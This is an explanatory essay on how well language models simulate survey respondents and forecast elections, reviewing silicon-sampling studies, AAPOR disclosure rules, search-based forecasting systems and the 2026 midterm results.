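Representation engineering could help separate the two. Researchers could use it to make a model choose Trump as often as Harris when asked for its own vote, then repeat the forecasts and simulations with nothing else changed. If the skew remained, the stated preference probably wasn't causing it. If the skew disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the intervention might also have changed what the model predicts about voters. To check for this, researchers could ask the altered model for facts unrelated to preference, such as each party's vote share in past elections.

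## Whether models can stand in for voters or forecast elections

A language model can forecast elections well even if it is a poor substitute for voters. A forecaster only has to produce a probability, and its probabilities are well calibrated if the candidates it gives a 70 percent chance win about 70 percent of the time. Replacing a survey sample is harder because the model has to reproduce how opinions differ between groups and how much people disagree within each group, which is what campaigns and researchers use surveys to learn.

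Statisticians split the spread of an answer $Y$ into a part within groups $G$ and a part between them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid G)]+\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid G])$$

In this invented example, half the public are Democrats and half are Republicans, and $Y$ is 1 for people who answer yes and 0 for everyone else.

| | Democrats, yes | Republicans, yes | Everyone, yes | Spread within parties | Spread between parties |
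|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Simulation that exaggerates party | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Simulation that flattens party | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Both simulations get the total exactly right, but the first has no dissenters in either party, and the parties hardly differ in the second. Researchers have encountered both problems.

### The original case for silicon sampling

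Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the original case that models can stand in for voters, using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They wrote a first-person profile for each respondent in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES, the academic survey that Yu and colleagues later used. Each profile had up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability of each candidate's name. They counted a Republican probability above 50 percent as a Republican vote.

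| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Republican probability, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share reported by respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Individual votes matched, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Individual votes matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Individual votes matched, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result. The model still matched 89 percent of that year's votes, although its average overstated Trump's support by 6 points, whereas model predictions for 2024 usually understated it.

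The profiles included each person's party, which probably explains much of this success. A rule that assigned every Democrat's vote to Biden and every Republican's to Trump would also have matched most votes. Among independents, whom the rule doesn't cover, GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard to predict because they know less about politics and are more conflicted about the candidates. That difficulty reasonably explains GPT-3's poor result, but it is also why pollsters need to interview independents.

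In another test, GPT-3 predicted respondents' answers to one 2016 question from their answers to eleven others. Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the associations in the simulated data differed from those in the human data by only 0.026. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reexamined this result under different configurations and found correlations between the human and simulated patterns ranging from 0.23 to 0.84. Researchers could therefore conclude that silicon sampling works well or barely works, depending on the configuration they tried. In a separate test on two psychological scales, configurations that did well on one measure generally did no better on the others, so no single setup was best.

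### Simulated people who are too alike

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the pollsters' association AAPOR, describes the main early criticism of simulating survey answers with models. In a test of ChatGPT, the simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and the results depended heavily on the prompt and model version.

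Critics of using models in place of voters gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 American National Election Studies respondents from 2016 and 2020 and simulated each person 30 times. The model rated groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its average ratings were fairly close to the human ones, but 48 percent of the estimated relationships between the ratings and traits such as age and income differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of the relationships that differed had the opposite sign. The model's answers to the same prompt also changed between April and July 2023, after OpenAI updated the model.

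Too little variation would mislead even someone who used the simulation only to plan a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether partisans now prefer their own party to the other by more than they did in 2012. The number of people needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96+2.33)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and the two constants give a 99 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. In the human data, $\delta$ was 7.8 and $\sigma$ was 31.4, so the survey needs about 300 partisans. In the ChatGPT data, $\delta$ was 12.5 and $\sigma$ was 16.1, which gives about 30. A survey of 30 real people would probably miss the change.

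### Tests against new surveys

Old surveys are an easy test because a model's training data may include their results. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), the survey company Verasight polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025. Morris then gave each person's demographics, party and ideology to several OpenAI models and asked how that person would answer.

The best model, GPT-4o-mini, put Trump's approval at 39 percent, compared with 42 percent in the survey. The newer GPT-5 did worse. GPT-4o-mini made much larger errors for subgroups and individual respondents. It estimated that 85 percent of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, when 70 percent did, and it misclassified about a fifth of the people who disapproved as supporters. It did worst on a question about a recent proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes.

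| | Survey | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the leading answer and left out almost a third of the public. People often haven't formed an opinion on a policy, but a model that has to answer as a persona can always produce one.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest simulation they could. They drew 1,000 personas from census records and used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote and other attitudes. GPT-5.4 reasoned about each persona and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.

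| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 |
| Pardons for January 6 | 5.4 |
| Statehood for Washington, D.C. | 8.8 |
| Budget priorities | 11.0 |
| Awareness of U.S. strikes in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

Verasight has a commercial interest in poor results like these, but the researchers also reported where the method did well. On the first two questions, it was almost as accurate as a new poll of 1,000 people would have been.

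GPT-5.4 may have contributed less to even those two results than it seems. The researchers weighted the personas to match political attitudes in the same interviews that supplied the benchmark answers. They also report that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95 percent of the variance in both questions. A simple rule that every Republican approves of Trump and every Democrat disapproves might therefore have come close to the benchmark too.

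Results by party were much worse, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Earlier simulations had exaggerated the differences between parties, but this one made them too small. Asking for probabilities instead of a single choice may have removed the exaggeration. The personas may also have narrowed the differences, because the researchers estimated party and 2024 vote with separate models based on demographics and location, which could give too many Democrats a past vote for Trump. Real surveys don't have this problem because both answers come from the same person.

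Adding information didn't reliably help. Putting current news in the prompt moved the personas toward the national figures in the news and made them more alike. Combining GPT with Claude left the overall error almost unchanged, which suggests the two have similar biases. In an earlier test of 52 questions, most of them on nonpolitical subjects such as health care and technology, GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 14.5 points.

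Morris and colleagues think fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on real survey answers, could also reduce the error, but they point out that questions about new events would require a new survey first. Morris's 2025 report cites a result from Kim and Lee, who combined a language model with survey data. For questions the survey had never asked, their model's estimates were within 3 points of the truth only about 12 percent of the time.

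Simulations have done better in some commercial tests. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that covered 57 surveys about personal-care products. The model ranked the products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90 percent of the reliability of people who take the same survey twice. Ranking products requires less accuracy than forecasting a vote share, because a model that overestimates every product by 10 points still puts them in the right order. Overestimating Harris's vote share by that much would make a forecast useless in a close election.

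### Filling gaps instead of replacing people

Defenders of silicon sampling can accept most of these results and still argue that models are useful alongside human respondents. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, according to Morris and colleagues, so every poll relies on assumptions about people who don't respond. Argyle and colleagues suggested using simulations to test question wordings and plan analyses before a survey. Rothschild and colleagues consider such pretesting much less risky than replacing respondents, because people still provide the final data.

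Using simulated answers to fill gaps in a sample is a more ambitious proposal. The safest version uses real answers to correct the model. Suppose a pollster has a prediction $f$ for each of $N$ profiles that represent the electorate, and real answers $y$ from $n$ randomly chosen people. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

For example, a model predicts that 60 percent of the electorate supports a policy. Among the 1,000 people a pollster interviewed, it predicted 59 percent, but the real figure was 50. The pollster subtracts the 9-point error and reports 51 percent. This removes the model's average bias, even if the bias is large.

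Whether the model also makes the poll more precise depends on how often it predicts individuals correctly. In an evenly divided electorate, each real answer has a variance of 0.25. If the model gets 80 percent of people right and its mistakes are balanced, the difference between answer and prediction, $y-f$, has a variance of 0.20, so 1,000 interviews give the precision of about 1,250 without the model. At 75 percent, the predictions don't improve precision. At 53 percent, GPT-3's rate for independents in 2020, they nearly double the variance, and the pollster would do better to ignore them or give them very little weight.

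The correction also needs responses from real people in the group. If a poll reaches no young Hispanic men, the model's errors for them can't be measured, and the estimate depends entirely on the model. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are least accurate for the people who are most expensive to reach. If so, the method works better for groups that pollsters can already interview than for the gaps it is supposed to fill.

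I would be more persuaded by gap-filling from richer data about real people.

The task force cites one promising example, in which Park and others built personas from interview transcripts. These personas predicted survey answers better than ones based on a list of traits, but the method requires interviewing people first.

### When a simulation is reported as a poll

AAPOR now asks researchers not to call simulated results polls, because the words "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come mainly from human respondents. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which AAPOR members amended in June, also requires researchers who publish AI-generated answers to identify them and explain how they produced them. Its definition of participants excludes answers "inferred" by AI, so these rules seem to cover PoSSUM, which infers votes from real people's posts.

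Not everyone follows this usage. Heartland Forward used the title *Maternal Health Poll* for results that Aaru produced in 2026. A reader who saw only the title would reasonably assume the results came from interviews with mothers.

A legislator who relied on the simulation would believe that 59 percent of the public wanted to limit local zoning rules, when in fact more people opposed the change than supported it and many had no opinion. Such errors tend to be largest for people in small groups.

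A skewed simulation could also distort polling averages. If nine real polls show a tie and one simulation gives Harris a 20-point lead, the simple average gives her a 2-point lead, which is as large as the average error of swing-state polls in 2024. Donors and campaigns might then spend money in the wrong states, and supporters of the losing candidate might find the real result harder to accept. The error could spread to simulations whose agents read election news, as Aaru's do, if that news reports the average.

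These harms are plausible, and the tests described here are good evidence that a synthetic poll can misstate public opinion by a lot. But the tests measured only the errors in simulations, not what happened to people who believed them, so they don't show how often a synthetic poll has changed a vote, a donation or a law.

### Forecasters that search and reason

Most of the 2024 studies gave a model a question and recorded its answer. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model improves when it can search for news and reason about it. They tested their system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all of which opened after June 1, 2023, past the models' training cutoffs.

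The system first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. For an election, it searches for articles on campaign finance and the economy as well as polls. A model rates the articles for relevance and summarizes the most relevant ones. Models then reason about the summaries and produce several forecasts, which the system combines with a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the influence of extreme values. The researchers fine-tuned one model on reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's.

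| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.250 |
| Best of 14 models without search (GPT-4) | 0.208 |
| Search and reasoning system | 0.179 |
| Crowd on the forecasting platforms | 0.149 |
| Average of the system and the crowd | 0.146 |

Search and reasoning closed about half the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. The system scored slightly better than the crowd (0.240 to 0.247, where lower is better) on forecasts where the crowd was unsure, the question was still fairly new and the system had found at least five relevant articles. But both scores are barely better than forecasting 50% every time, so this isn't strong evidence that the system could call a close state.

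These results show that models can forecast better than their answers to a bare question suggest. They don't show how far models still trail human forecasters today, because they date from early 2024 and current models are far more capable.

### A conventional forecast of 2024

A statistical model that didn't use a language model did well in 2024. According to ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*, Peter Enns and others used presidential approval and economic conditions in each state to estimate that Harris had a 25 percent chance of winning. Their data came from 100 days before the election, about a week after Biden withdrew.

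The forecast has a Brier score of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for PoSSUM, about 0.26 for Aaru's national forecast and 0.90 for the forecast that Bradshaw and colleagues computed from GPT-4o. However, choosing a successful forecast after the election makes conventional methods look better than they were. Of eight academic models that forecast the Electoral College before the vote, five predicted a Trump win and three a Harris win.

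The Enns model is still a useful benchmark because it needs so little information. A language model that can read every news story of the campaign should be able to beat a forecast based on approval ratings and economic data from July. If it can't, the extra information hasn't improved its forecast.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 3, 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both the House and the Senate, tested newer models on an election they could not have memorized. About two weeks before the vote, a blogger questioned ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026). When Wheeler told them to read polls, betting markets and his own forecasting model, all ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

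The chatbots clearly benefited from the polls and markets, but they may have done little more than repeat them. Wheeler points out that ten chatbots reading the same few websites produce something closer to one forecast than to ten independent ones. He also asked for winners instead of probabilities, so we can't tell which chatbots were nearly certain and which were guessing.

Human forecasters and markets set a high standard. Morris (2026) compared the final forecasts, including his own site's, in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

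| Chance of a Democratic majority | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (betting market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (betting market) | 94% | 75.5% |

Ranking forecasters on a single event mostly rewards confidence. Because Democrats won the House, whoever gave them the highest chance gets the best score, and a 100 percent forecast made without any data would have beaten every forecast in the table.

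Individual races are more informative. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for its superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and 0.101 for Polymarket. The comparison covers 16 races and assumes a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. Iowa accounts for about two fifths of the difference, because the superforecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52 percent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 percent.

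Prediction markets may be hardest to beat just before an election. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found markets no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the midterm race, but better near the end. An AI system that only matches the market on election eve could be copying it, so a forecast made months earlier is a better test of skill.

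Neither Wheeler's experiment nor Verasight's simulation of Senate voters can settle whether the best current systems match superforecasters. Wheeler's chatbots gave no probabilities. Verasight's simulation did slightly worse than polling averages, but it didn't test a system that searches for news and reasons about it.

### What a fair test requires

Researchers should publish their forecasts before the vote, along with the model, the prompts and the rule for combining answers. Otherwise they can choose the version that happened to come closest to the result. If a team runs 20 versions with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will typically be within about 0.2 points of the result by luck alone.

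If a model is tested on a past election, its training data and any articles it can retrieve must date from before that election. The choice of forecast dates can also leak the answer. Halawi and colleagues simulated forecasts on several dates for each question and did not base those dates on when the question was settled. A question such as "Will a candidate withdraw by August?" is settled early only if the candidate withdraws, so a schedule based on the settlement date would have revealed the answer.

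The forecast should also use several wordings, fixed in advance, and report the results for all of them.

Every test needs simple baselines. For a presidential forecast, these include the previous election's map, that map shifted by the national polls, and the polling average. For a simulated survey, a good baseline is the sampling error of an ordinary poll, which Morris and colleagues estimated by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from their real interviews. A simulation with errors no larger than that is as accurate as a new poll on the same question.

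A simulated survey also has to be accurate for groups and individuals, because errors can cancel out in the total, as they did in Yu and colleagues' simulation of the 2020 election. Accurate predictions for individuals don't guarantee an accurate total either. Duan and colleagues found that decision models predicted individual survey answers almost as well as strong language models did, but made much larger errors in vote shares.

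The hardest requirement to meet is a large number of elections. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.06 across races, 64 independent races are needed for an average advantage of 0.015, like that of Good Judgment's superforecasters, to reach twice its standard error. The superforecasters' comparison covered only 16 races, all on the same day. Forecasting elections for governors, mayors and foreign parliaments would provide enough races much sooner than forecasting presidential elections alone.
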